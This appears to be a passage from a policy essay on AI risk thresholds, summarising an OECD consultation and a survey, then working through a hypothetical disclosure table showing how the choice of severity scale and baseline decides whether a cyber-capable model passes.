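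A public consultation ran on the OECD's AI policy website from 26 July to 1 October 2024. It had six open-ended questions and 45 respondents, at least three of whom also took the survey. For setting thresholds, 12 respondents stressed expert assessment and 8 stressed public consultation. The organisers advertised the consultation on the website, by email and on LinkedIn, so the respondents were probably not typical of the public.

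Schuett and colleagues call their findings suggestive rather than authoritative. The survey did not directly ask whether thresholds are a good way to govern AI, and may have implied that they are. Its question about who should set thresholds does not cover who should choose the severity scales and baselines used to apply them. The paper reports that 116 participants finished the survey and 55 did not, which adds up to 171, not 166.

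### A one-page disclosure

A standard could combine several of these ideas by requiring developers to publish a short disclosure with each assessment. For example, a developer might want to release a model that could help people carry out cyberattacks.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Acceptable level | The model may add at most 0.5 percentage points to the yearly probability of a catastrophic attack |
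| Severity scale A | An attack is catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes losses above $1 billion |
| Severity scale B | An attack is catastrophic if it kills at least 10 people, whatever the losses |
| Recent baseline | The risk with the developer's previous model |
| Original baseline | The risk before the developer's first model |
| Developer's choice | Scale A, because it resembles the legal definition, and the recent baseline, because the previous model will stay on sale |
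| Main objection | An association of water companies wants scale B, because scale A leaves out an attack that could kill 40 people |
| Harms left out | Fraud, and attacks too small for either scale |

The disclosure then gives the estimated yearly probability of two attacks.

| Attack | Original baseline | Recent baseline | With the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a water supply, killing 40 people with no other injuries or large losses | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
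| On a payment system, costing $3 billion and injuring nobody | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Only the attack on the payment system is catastrophic under scale A, and only the attack on the water supply is catastrophic under scale B.

| Severity scale | Baseline | Added probability, in percentage points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Recent | 0.3 | Acceptable |
| A | Original | 0.9 | Not acceptable |
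| B | Recent | 0.7 | Not acceptable |
| B | Original | 1.1 | Not acceptable |

The developer chose the only combination under which the model passes. The developer may have had good reasons, but readers can now see how much the pass depends on them.

The disclosure has to show all four combinations. An auditor who started with scale B and the original baseline and changed one choice at a time would find that the model failed each time. She might conclude that neither choice mattered, although changing both reverses the verdict. Showing every combination is easy for two choices with two options each, but ten such choices would produce 1,024 verdicts.

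The standard would also have to specify the scales and baselines. Otherwise the developer could compare scale A with another scale that also left out the attack on the water supply, and report that its verdict did not depend on the scale. As with the competing cancer models, the standard would also need a rule for conflicting verdicts, and that rule would determine whether the developer could release this model.
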